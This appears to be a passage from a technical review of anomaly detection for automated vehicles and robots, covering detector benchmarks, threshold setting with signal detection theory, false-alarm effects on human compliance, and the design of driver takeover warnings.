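Much of the older research tested detectors on collections of small photographs, for instance by checking whether a detector trained on one collection could recognise pictures from another as unfamiliar. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest. Many were reported as AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, which does not help a designer much. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a detector in use has a single threshold, so it also reports the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies. A useless detector would flag about 95% of the normal inputs too. The two measures favoured different detectors for one of the benchmark's nine types of anomaly.

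More recent experiments report detection and false alarms on tasks closer to real use.

| Study | Test | Problems caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, camera on the robot's wrist | Surgical tasks, simulated and real | 95.6% of failed runs | 2.5% of successful runs |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | The same tasks | 46.2% of failed runs | None in 80 successful runs |
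| Römer and colleagues | Five robot tasks, two of them real | 91% of failed runs | 35% of successful runs |
| Dario and colleagues, three monitors together | Synthetic images of runways | 48% of wrong answers | 39% of correct answers |

The surgical result is the most encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained a model on successful demonstrations to learn how the camera picture normally changes over the next four steps, given the commands sent to the robot. A score rises when the picture changes in a way the commands do not explain. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

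In the same study, the method caught 98.7% of the failures that the experimenters caused deliberately but 87.8% of those that arose naturally, and the lower figure is probably the better guide to real use. The results also call for caution because the tissue was synthetic and all the demonstrations came from one operator. The drop from 95.6% to 46.2% with the fixed camera shows why any detection rate should be reported with the sensor that produced it.

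Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when the robot's view is unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a network on only familiar data to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar data, so they use the size of its error as the score. Requiring both signs still led to false alarms on about a third of successful runs. Raising an alarm on either sign alone caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. A stricter way of setting the threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but it also reduced detection to 72% of failures.

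For the runway model, Dario and colleagues combined the check on declared conditions with a novelty check and a monitor of the model's internal features. The novelty check used only four properties of each image, such as brightness and colour saturation. The monitors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately, so better scoring methods and smoothing over time would probably improve the results. Still, Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

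### Unfamiliar inputs the model gets right

The runway experiment also shows why even a much better novelty detector might not make a good warning. When the experimenters added heavy artificial fog, the model still found the runway correctly in 71% of the images. The novelty check rejected 94% of those correct answers because it correctly detected that the fog was unlike the training images.

Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs, like the roadworks in the inventory. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of which test images were unfamiliar. In most of the tests involving new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately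 altered to fool the model. These figures come from the older kind of photo benchmark, but the argument does not depend on them.

It is unclear where familiar conditions end and unfamiliar ones begin. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no definite point at which the pictures stopped being familiar. For a driver, the useful threshold is when the car starts making too many mistakes.

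### Why no detector catches every novelty

Detecting unfamiliar conditions is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a detector that learns only from familiar data can get close to the best possible performance, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They show that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and also in some cases without overlap. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

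Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself, even if the detector can use any rule and any number of examples. Infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar would fit the familiar examples, however many there are, so the examples alone cannot determine which boundary is the true one.

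Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable. If every unfamiliar input is at least some known distance from every familiar one, the detector can accept only inputs closer than that to a training example. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will raise fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar region also has a known maximum size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

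These theorems describe worst cases, so detectors can still be useful in practice. A camera view caked in snow looks very different from a clear one, and Fang and colleagues find that detection is possible for images that differ clearly in both content and style. A rare road sign that differs from a common one only by a small symbol is much harder to detect. A maker can reasonably claim to detect the particular kinds of novelty it has tested, but the theory does not support a claim to detect every kind of unfamiliar condition.

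### Monitoring errors and specific hazards

Researchers usually answer both objections by predicting when the model will be wrong instead of looking for novelty in general. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging every monitor by how well it predicts the model's errors. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) trains a second network, called a mentor, to predict whether the first network's answer is correct, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A mentor needs examples of answers marked right or wrong, so it can still perform poorly on kinds of failure that were rare or absent in its training.

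In the runway tests, the monitor of the model's internal features was designed to spot errors. On ordinary images, it caught about as many errors as the novelty check, with fewer than half as many false alarms. But on images with strong noise, the model was wrong 82% of the time, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors, probably because the noise had also corrupted the features it depended on. The novelty check rejected every noisy image. Dario and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

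Sometimes a system can measure its errors directly. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds can wait and compare the prediction with the cyclist's actual position, without human labels. A run of bad predictions is good evidence that the car's prediction model no longer fits the traffic around it, even if the scene looks familiar. However, this evidence comes only after the errors have occurred, and many tasks offer no such comparison. Similar checks during a task can show whether the assumptions behind an earlier forecast still hold.

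Specific hazards are often easier to detect than novelty. In the surgical experiments, one fault made the camera repeat old frames. A novelty detector that examined single frames from the wrist camera caught this in only one of ten runs, since a frozen picture of a normal scene looks normal. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for a fault this simple. Software could, for example, look for exactly identical frames.

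A warning from a specific monitor also directs the driver to an action in the inventory, such as cleaning the lens, while an "unfamiliar scene" warning suggests no particular action and may well be a false alarm. For now, a general novelty score might therefore be more useful for triggering the car to save a recording for its maker. False alarms would then take up storage space instead of distracting the driver, and the recordings could reveal limits missing from the inventory.

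## Setting the threshold for a warning

For any detector, the maker must decide how high the score has to be before the driver gets a warning. The ranking method in the previous section finds the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, but the maker still has to choose that rate. The right choice depends on how rare the problems are, how serious each kind of error is, and how people behave once they have learnt that a warning is often wrong.

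### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes any detector, human or machine, by its threshold and its sensitivity, which is how well its scores separate real problems from normal conditions. A maker can move the threshold at will, but can raise sensitivity only by improving the detector, for example with better sensors.

Suppose a car's scores on normal stretches of road form a bell curve centred on 0. Its scores on stretches outside the system's range form another, centred on 3.4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1.7, halfway between the centres, the car detects roughly 95% of the problem stretches and wrongly flags roughly 5% of the normal ones. Raising the threshold to 2.55 cuts false alarms to about 0.5%, but detection falls to 80%. Because the curves overlap, lowering the threshold to reduce misses always adds false alarms.

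The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of problems detected and $F$ is the share of normal cases wrongly flagged. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. For the higher threshold, $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.005)$ is −2.58, which gives a d′ of 3.42.

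Many real warnings have a much lower d′. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested a simulated collision alert that detected 78% of conflicts and flagged 29% of harmless aircraft, which gives a d′ of 1.33. Lowering the threshold far enough to detect 95% of conflicts would have caused the alert to flag about 62% of harmless aircraft, assuming bell-shaped score distributions.

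Lowering the threshold also makes warnings come earlier, as with the running total of prediction errors in the previous section. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones and Hansman, 2007) describes the same trade-off between early and unnecessary alerts in collision warnings.

### When problems are rare

In this example, 100 of 10,000 stretches of driving are outside the system's range. Setting A uses the lower of the two thresholds above, and setting B uses the higher one. The results are rounded slightly.

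| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Problems missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 normal stretches | 495 | About 50 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 16% | 62% |
| Share of silent stretches in which all is well | 99.95% | 99.80% |

Setting A wrongly flags only one normal stretch in twenty, but about five in six of its warnings are false because normal stretches outnumber problem ones 99 to 1. It therefore gives about five false warnings for every problem stretch.

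If $p$ is the share of stretches with a problem, known as the base rate, the share of warnings that are true is

$$\frac{Hp}{Hp + F(1-p)}$$

With setting A, this share rises to 68% in a snowy region where one stretch in ten is a problem, and falls to 2% in a mild region where one in a thousand is. The detector and threshold are the same in both places, but drivers in the mild region would have good reason to think the warning was broken.

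Moving from B to A detects 15 more problems and adds 445 false alarms. If users obeyed every warning, A would be better only when a miss does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm (445 ÷ 15). That could be the case when a miss could mean a crash and a false alarm might only mean steering by hand for a minute. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically assume misses are more harmful and set thresholds low. But drivers have to keep obeying A's 460 extra warnings, only about 3% of which are true.

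### The "cry wolf" effect

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly to later warnings or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Hospital computer systems for ordering drugs and tests produce so many unimportant alerts that clinicians also ignore the critical ones, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a page on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

Suppose drivers heed half of A's warnings and nine tenths of B's, whether the warnings are true or false. B then protects drivers in 72 of the 100 problem stretches (0.9 × 80), and A in about 48 (0.5 × 95). B also causes only about 45 needless responses, compared with almost 250 for A. B is therefore better however serious a miss is. For A to protect as many drivers as B, drivers would have to heed 76% of its warnings, knowing that most are false.

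These compliance rates are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. Schuler and Yang (2022), in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, pooled eight sets of experiments in which people responded to an imperfect aid while doing another task. Compliance rose by about 0.82 percentage points for each extra point in the share of warnings that were true. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found a rise of 0.74 points in a larger analysis. The shares for A and B differ by about 45 points, so compliance should differ by 34 to 37 points at these rates, close to the 40 assumed here. But average compliance in the eight sets was only 45%, so both settings might protect fewer drivers than the example suggests.

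Both analyses measured how often people acted on a warning without checking it. Checking first is often sensible, and being able to check can weaken the cry wolf effect. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant. Participants who could not check the alarms often ignored them when most were false. Those who could check ignored far fewer, but a heavier workload led them to ignore alarms again. A driver can check a warning about missing lane markings by looking at the road. A warning that the scene is unfamiliar to the software is much harder to check, so it may produce a stronger cry wolf effect.

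Checking also takes time. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone and watched its gauges for failures. In busy periods, pilots whose warning system was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm sounded. Pilots with a perfect system took 4.5 seconds, and those with one prone to misses took 4. The false-alarm group then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-system group before responding.

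In these busy periods, the false-alarm group detected only 42% of failures, while pilots with no alarm detected 92%. In quiet periods, every group detected every failure. The groups were small and each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a delay of this size would use up all of the driver's available time in most rows of the worked inventory.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

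*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) derives a prediction from Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance on silence. A rational user should decide whether to comply with a warning based only on how often warnings are true, and whether to rely on silence based only on how often silence is justified. In the driving example, silence is slightly more trustworthy under A than under B, so when no warning is on, drivers should relax at least as much under A, even though most of its warnings are false.

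Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alarm for gauge failures, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms erred only by giving false alarms, and the other only by missing failures. The experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect.

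In the false-alarm group, the alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they tracked the target less accurately during silence than students with the perfect alarm did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, while students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds and students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. Students in the miss group also tracked the target less accurately, but they responded to alarms as fast as students with the perfect alarm. Misses therefore reduced only students' reliance on silence, while false alarms also reduced their compliance with alarms.

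This was an extreme test, because the false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials. When an alarm is almost certain within seconds, it is reasonable to glance at the gauge before it sounds. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and two others: that the frequent sounds were distracting, and that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the whole system.

Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with more moderate error rates. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Participants relied on them when red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them no detectable weight when red cues were right 75% of the time. In the other two groups, changing the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect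 on compliance with red cues.

Participants received feedback after every image, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. This counts against the simplest version of the noticeability explanation. With only 15 people in each group, though, a small effect on compliance could have gone undetected. The task also closely resembles the visual search described in the opening section, so the two results are better treated as one line of evidence.

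Other experiments do not show that false alarms are worse than misses. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis, found no evidence that false alarms harmed performance more in a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which people were more sensitive to misses. Compliance with warnings dropped by roughly 25% when the share of correct warnings fell from 90% to 70%, and reliance on silence dropped by as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%.

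Wickens and Colcombe even found an advantage in a lower threshold. They compared two groups of 12 student pilots who steered while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. One group's alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, while the other's made four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts more accurately and steered better. But the lower threshold reduced the share of true alerts only slightly, from 78% to a little over 70%, because conflicts made up about half of the cases. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to rare hazards. In the driving example, the same kind of change reduces the share of true warnings from 62% to 16%.

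### The 70% figure

A widely cited rule is that a warning aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who took 35 data points from 20 studies, by Schuler's count. They compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each comparison by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that were correct, including the times it correctly gave no warning.

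*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter criteria. The researchers used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance. Their line crossed at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies included a comparison in which people did worse with the aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two studies, the researchers could not have calculated a crossing point.

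They also looked for a minimum share of true warnings and found none. Their data show why one might not exist. In a visual search task by St. John and Manes, only 23% of one aid's alerts were true, yet the aid clearly improved performance. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true, and the alarm made performance much worse. The searchers had no other task, so they could check false alerts without neglecting anything else. The students in Dixon's experiment were using a joystick to track a target and had to take their attention off it each time they checked an alarm.

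Reliability is an especially poor guide when problems are rare. Setting A is right in 95% of stretches and setting B in over 99%, so both easily pass the 70% test. A warning light that never came on would also pass, because it would be right in the 99% of stretches that have no problem.

Rein and colleagues met this difficulty when they applied their result to a tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close. The tool's reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of harmless encounters it correctly ignored, and below the interval when they left these out. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which encounters to count. Similarly, adding thousands of empty summer roads to the test of a car's warning would raise its measured reliability without making it more useful in snow.

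An aid that is less than 70% reliable can still help. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* tested alarms prone to misses, with reliabilities from about 69% to 94%. Every group with an alarm did better than people without one. However, the group with the least reliable alarm had to pay more attention to monitoring, and its relative performance on another task declined. Whether such an alarm is a net benefit depends on how important the other task is.

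Schuler found a second figure near 70%, which describes how people behave rather than whether the aid helps them. In the pooled experiments, people tended to switch from checking warnings to obeying them unchecked when about 70% of warnings were true. They tended to stop checking during silence when it was correct about 60% of the time. The data on checking came from only three studies for warnings and two for silence.

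### Warnings graded by likelihood

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable a problem is, such as amber for "possible" and red for "probable". Designers hope users will respond readily to red because most false alarms will be amber. Some displays instead show the system's uncertainty on a continuous scale.

A maker could combine the two settings by showing a red warning above B's threshold and an amber one between A's and B's. Per 10,000 stretches, drivers would then see about 130 red warnings, 62% of them true, and 460 amber ones, 3% of them true. If drivers heeded 90% of the red warnings and 20% of the amber ones, this would protect them in 75 of the 100 problem stretches.

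This is far more than the 48 for A alone but only three more than for B alone, and it requires 460 amber lights. If those lights reduced drivers' compliance with red from 90% to 86%, the gain over B alone would disappear. The amber level is therefore worth adding only if it requires very little of drivers, perhaps as a quiet reminder to watch the road.

The experimental results are mixed. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) compared an ordinary alarm with a four-level one while participants steered with a joystick and monitored a set of numbers. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the four-level alarm improved monitoring when steering was difficult, but did not improve steering. Schuler notes that only six students took part, although they completed roughly 8,000 trials.

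Wickens and Colcombe added a middle level to the collision alert in their own experiments and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots steered about 7% less accurately with three levels than with two. The middle level covered aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, just inside or just outside the limit for a conflict. These were the hardest cases to judge, so the alert drew pilots' attention but did little to help them decide whether there was a conflict.

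NHTSA researchers examined 6,000 activations of collision-avoidance systems in heavy trucks on real roads. High-priority warnings were the most likely to come when the driver needed to act, while lower-priority ones were generally advisory. Makers can therefore grade warnings meaningfully, but this finding does not show that drivers responded better to graded warnings than they would have to a single level of warning.

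### Choosing the threshold

The maker can choose a threshold in the following order, using the finished warning instead of the detector's raw frame-by-frame output.

1. Define a problem by what the user should do. For example, count a stretch as a problem if an informed driver would want to take over, even if the scene looks ordinary. Treat a warning that comes too late for the driver to act as a miss. The engineers who tested the air traffic tool did this, since it completely missed very few conflicts but warned of some too late.

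2. Estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use, separately for each region and season in which the rate differs much. Test sets usually contain far more problems than real driving does, so the share of true warnings in a test set will be too high.

3. For several candidate thresholds, calculate the detected problems, misses and false alarms per 10,000 stretches, and the share of warnings that are true. Also work out how many warnings a typical driver would get in a month, and note what sets off the false ones. In an NHTSA field test of forward crash warnings, false alarms made drivers' acceptance mixed, but acceptance was not significantly related to the number of alerts. The cause of a false alarm may therefore matter as well as the count.

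4. Set a range for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A single figure would suggest more precision than anyone has. The cost of a false alarm should include the risk of an unnecessary takeover and the chance that an irritated driver will switch the warning off.

5. Measure how many warnings people heed at each candidate threshold, and how quickly. Participants should have a realistic second task and a realistic mix of true and false warnings, because both affect compliance. Measure what they do during silence as well, since false alarms may make them watch more closely and a very quiet system may make them watch less.

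6. Calculate the total cost of each candidate. If a miss costs 30 times as much as a false alarm, and drivers heed warnings at the rates assumed earlier, setting A leaves 52.5 problems unprotected and causes 247.5 needless responses. Its cost is 30 × 52.5 + 247.5, or about 1,820 units. Setting B costs 30 × 28 + 45, or 885. If drivers obeyed every warning, the costs would be almost equal, at 645 and 650.

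7. Repeat the calculation across the whole range of costs, base rates and compliance rates. If the best threshold changes with small differences in these figures, collect better data before choosing. If every threshold leaves too many drivers unprotected, the maker needs a more sensitive detector, a narrower operating domain or a car that can respond safely without the driver.

8. After release, compare the share of true warnings with the forecast, and repeat the exercise whenever the software, the sensors or the places where people drive change. The car's own records will leave out missed problems, just as they leave out undetected limits, but the maker can estimate them by reviewing a random sample of silent stretches, with extra samples from conditions already listed as difficult.

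## Designing the warning the user sees

After setting a threshold, the maker has to decide what drivers will see, hear or feel when the score crosses it, and what they should do in response. Most of the evidence comes from driving-simulator experiments with a few dozen people each. Many of these compared a display with no display, so they are better evidence that having a warning helps than that one design works better than another.

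### One alarm or several levels

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a single symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers used a simulated automated car while doing other tasks, and one group saw the symbol. According to Hopkins's University of Toronto thesis, *Human Automation Coordination* (2019), it was a cartoon face with a questioning look that appeared three seconds before an unclear situation. Only some of these situations required the driver to step in. The symbol increased the minimum time to collision (the time left before an impact if nothing changed) by an average of 1.1 seconds. Drivers who saw it also understood better that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more.

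A display with several levels can also show how uncertain the system is. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) used an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number giving its rate. Thirty-four people spent 20 minutes in a simulated automated car on a foggy motorway while doing a visual search task on a tablet. For one group, the heartbeat rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell from a kilometre to 90 metres. The other group saw no heartbeat. In thick fog near the end, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle, and both groups got a takeover request, a signal to resume control, seven seconds before the collision would have happened.

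The two groups reacted about equally fast, in 2.1 and 2.4 seconds, but drivers with the heartbeat display handled the takeover better. At the closest point they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They had also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation midway. The display probably helped because drivers already knew more about the surrounding traffic when the request came.

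As visibility fell from one fog level to the next, participants who saw the heartbeat also reported less trust, looked at the road more and did less of the search task, while the other group barely changed. Lee and See would call this better resolution, and it is a good argument for showing several levels. However, Kunze and colleagues did not test the heartbeat against a single symbol, so it is unclear how much the extra levels added.

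The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it said the drive took more effort, and they completed fewer search tasks even in clear air. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat.

Two or three warning levels are probably enough for a car, as long as each requires a different response from the driver, such as watching the road more closely or taking over. The experiments on graded alarms in the previous section gave mixed results, and a level that doesn't change what the driver should do only gives them more to look at.

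### Continuous display or message on change

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a continuous display with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Seven stacked boxes on the dashboard filled or emptied as the automation became more or less reliable, and a red marker showed the level below which drivers could no longer count on it. Hopkins reports that drivers with the display trusted the automation less and took over faster when necessary, but also did more of a side task. They seem to have taken a high level to mean they could look away from the road. How safe it is to rely on the absence of a warning in this way depends on how accurate the display is.

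By contrast, drivers with the heartbeat display did less of their side task, as did drivers with a green, yellow and red confidence bar in an experiment by Stockert and colleagues (2015). The bar also led drivers to brake about four seconds sooner when the automation failed. Hopkins suggests that the difference in side-task effects may depend on how much of the driving the car does and how much information the display gives. The amount of automation cannot be the whole explanation, because the cars in both the snow and heartbeat experiments steered and controlled their own speed.

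Hopkins compared a continuous display with a takeover request. The 36 drivers, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Nineteen got the takeover request, an orange picture of hands on a steering wheel with a two-second beep, six seconds before the lane keeping failed. The other 17 had a version of Helldin's seven-level display at the edge of their view of the road. The display fell to level five 26 seconds before a failure. Six seconds before the failure, it crossed the red marker and the same beep sounded. All the drivers also drove without a display for comparison.

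Some failures happened at junctions, where the car followed the edge line into a turning lane. Others had no visible cause, and the table shows what drivers had done before these.

| Before the failure | Takeover request | Same drivers, no display | Reliability display | Same drivers, no display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put their hands on the wheel | 100% | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| Took over | 41% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

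Drivers with the reliability display took over about two seconds sooner than those with the takeover request. They also steered more smoothly at junctions, but did not drive clearly better at the other failures. Hopkins warns that the comparison was unfair because the display never dropped without a failure following, which in effect made it a longer warning that was always right. A real display would drop and recover many times on an ordinary drive. A simple message 26 seconds ahead might also have worked just as well.

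Continuous displays can also draw attention away from the road. In an experiment by Kraft and colleagues (2018), which Hopkins describes, drivers preferred a display with six indicators to a simpler one, but they spent more time looking at it than at the road. In the thesis *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, Helldin found that showing operators how a system reasons and performs can improve their trust calibration, though it may also increase their workload and slow their decisions. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen used augmented reality to show drivers what the car could sense. The drivers adjusted their trust better, but the display had no major safety benefits.

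The best choice is probably a small, quiet display that drivers can consult, and a message when the reading reaches a level that requires action. The heartbeat display flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose, and the seven-level display beeped at the marker. Neither experiment tested its display without these signals, so some of the benefit may have come from the signals alone.

### Sight, sound and touch

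Drivers react faster to sound and vibration than to visual signals, partly because driving already occupies their eyes. A driver reading a tablet may miss a dashboard symbol. However, a symbol or short text explains the problem better and stays visible for anyone who missed the sound. Urgent warnings should therefore combine a visual signal with sound or vibration.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a simulator study of trust in automated driving, cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which warnings that used three senses had no clear advantage over those that used two. The choice of senses also had no reliable effect on trust. Less urgent warnings can stay silent, so that a sound always means the driver has to act.

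Colours and animations need testing, because drivers can misread them. Hopkins first drew the hands on the steering wheel in red, but changed them to orange after trying the design with human-factors experts. Red could have suggested that the failure was already happening. Kunze and colleagues found that an animation of a racing heartbeat had no significant effect on drivers' own heart rates or frustration, although it might seem likely to make people anxious.

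### Lead time

Takeover requests in published experiments usually come three to eight seconds before the automation fails, with an average of six, according to Hopkins. Sensors may not reach far enough ahead to give that much warning. She notes that one Tesla manual gave a forward monitoring range of 160 metres, which a car travelling at 80 km/h covers in about seven seconds. At 110 km/h, it takes just over five.

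Six seconds gave almost all the drivers in her experiment time to put their hands on the wheel, but only about 40% of those who received the takeover request took over before the failure. Some may have waited to see what the car would do, since the failures were not dangerous. Wu and colleagues found that longer lead times increased trust without confusing drivers, but earlier warnings are more often false, as the previous section explained.

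Where a weather feed or a list of roadworks gives earlier notice, the car could first alert the driver to pay attention, then request a takeover when the camera confirms the problem. If the car still cannot give about six seconds' notice, it should slow down, or the maker should exclude those roads from the operating domain.

Lead time should also be consistent. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 36 drivers negotiate a simulated roundabout with slightly mistimed warnings. The timing errors were small for one group and larger for the other. Trust was higher with small errors and grew over time, but it declined with large errors. In the large-error group, the worst-timed warnings also made driving less safe. Unpredictable timing can therefore reduce trust even when the warning correctly identifies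 the hazard.

### Giving the reason

Drivers often do not know why they have to take over. Hopkins cites an experiment by Naujoks and colleagues (2017) in which drivers took over about equally well whether the cause was a sharp bend, missing lane lines or temporary lines, apparently because they did not understand the reason for the request. However, nobody had explained the system's limits to them, and the request came as the system failed, so they had little chance to act on a reason.

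Her own results suggest that knowing the reason helps. All her drivers had learnt that the car's automation might switch off at junctions. Without a display, they put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds earlier at junctions than at failures with no visible cause, and they did 36% less of a side task in the half-minute before.

Including the reason for a warning also lets drivers check it, which can weaken the cry wolf effect. Drivers who see "lane lines unclear" know what to look for on the road, whereas "system confidence 42%" gives them nothing specific to check.

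All the drivers in a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) asked to see the automation's level of certainty, although those who trusted the system more wanted less information overall. A display with graded levels can show this certainty, so the short text message can be used to state the cause. If the detector has established only that the scene is unfamiliar, the message should not include a guessed cause.

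### The action to ask for

Designers can use a warning to ask the driver to watch the road, hold the wheel or take over. Gold and colleagues (2013) tested asking drivers, six seconds before an uncertain event, to watch the road and take over only if the situation became critical. Drivers found this request useful and comfortable. However, the experimenters compared it only with manual driving, so, as Hopkins points out, the results cannot show whether it improved automated driving.

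Her own experiment shows that a clear takeover request can still fail. Drivers had to turn the wheel more than five degrees to switch off the lane keeping, and holding it was not enough. Although they had practised this beforehand, many drivers who received the request put their hands on the wheel before the failure without taking over. Some may have believed they were already in control, and she recommends a more sensitive wheel.

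Each warning should specify one action for the driver, drawn from the maker's inventory of limits, and the controls should respond to that action as drivers expect. The car should also confirm when the driver has control. Otherwise, driver and car could each leave the steering to the other.

### When the display is wrong

An inaccurate confidence display can lead drivers to take over unnecessarily or fail to take over when they need to. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts tested 20 drivers in a simulator with a display that matched the car's reliability only some of the time. When the display was accurate, drivers trusted the car more and made more correct decisions about taking over.

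*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* examined how drivers responded to notifications in a car that sometimes drifted out of its lane. Fewer drivers responded late when the notifications coincided exactly with the need to take over. Drivers were least likely to take over before the drift when the notifications matched that need poorly and the drivers could not see why the car was drifting. Some also responded later, which the experimenters discuss as a "cry wolf" effect.

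Drivers in that study rated the notifications useful and acceptable whether or not they were accurate. A manufacturer that relied on customer surveys could therefore miss inaccurate notifications. Comparing each level of the display with what happened next on the road would work better. If drivers need to take over about as often at level three as at level five, the display should merge those levels.

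A display whose reading stays high when it should fall may be the most dangerous, because drivers can learn to look away while the reading is high. They could then be less prepared for a failure than drivers with no display. If the display loses the data it depends on, it should replace the reading with a fault message so that drivers don't mistake the last reading for the current one.

### Warnings triggered by the user's behaviour

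The warnings described so far depend only on the state of the system. Software can also monitor how people use a system and warn them when they seem to trust it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested this with 70 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each of 24 points, participants either let the drone inspect the road or examined the picture themselves. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm. In a separate test, people who examined the pictures themselves were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm.

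The software infers trust from each choice. Let $P_{\text{trust}}$ be the user's estimate of the drone's chance of success, $P_{\text{auto}}$ the drone's actual chance and $P_{\text{man}}$ the user's own chance. Someone who chooses automatic inspection presumably thinks that the drone will do better than they would. The method therefore defines overtrust as

$$P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$$

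and undertrust as

$$P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

Choosing automatic inspection in the storm counted as one sign of overtrust, because people were right 79% of the time in those conditions and the drone only 50%. Participants in two of the four groups saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if their latest choice and at least one of the two before it showed the same error.

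The weather changed after every eight points. Among people who started in good weather, those who could get the message inspected 19% of the points themselves at first and 50% in the storm. Those without it inspected 23% at first and 28% in the storm. Among people who started in the storm, those who could get the message inspected 45% at first and 22% in good weather. Without it, the share fell from 46% to 32%, a change that was not statistically significant.

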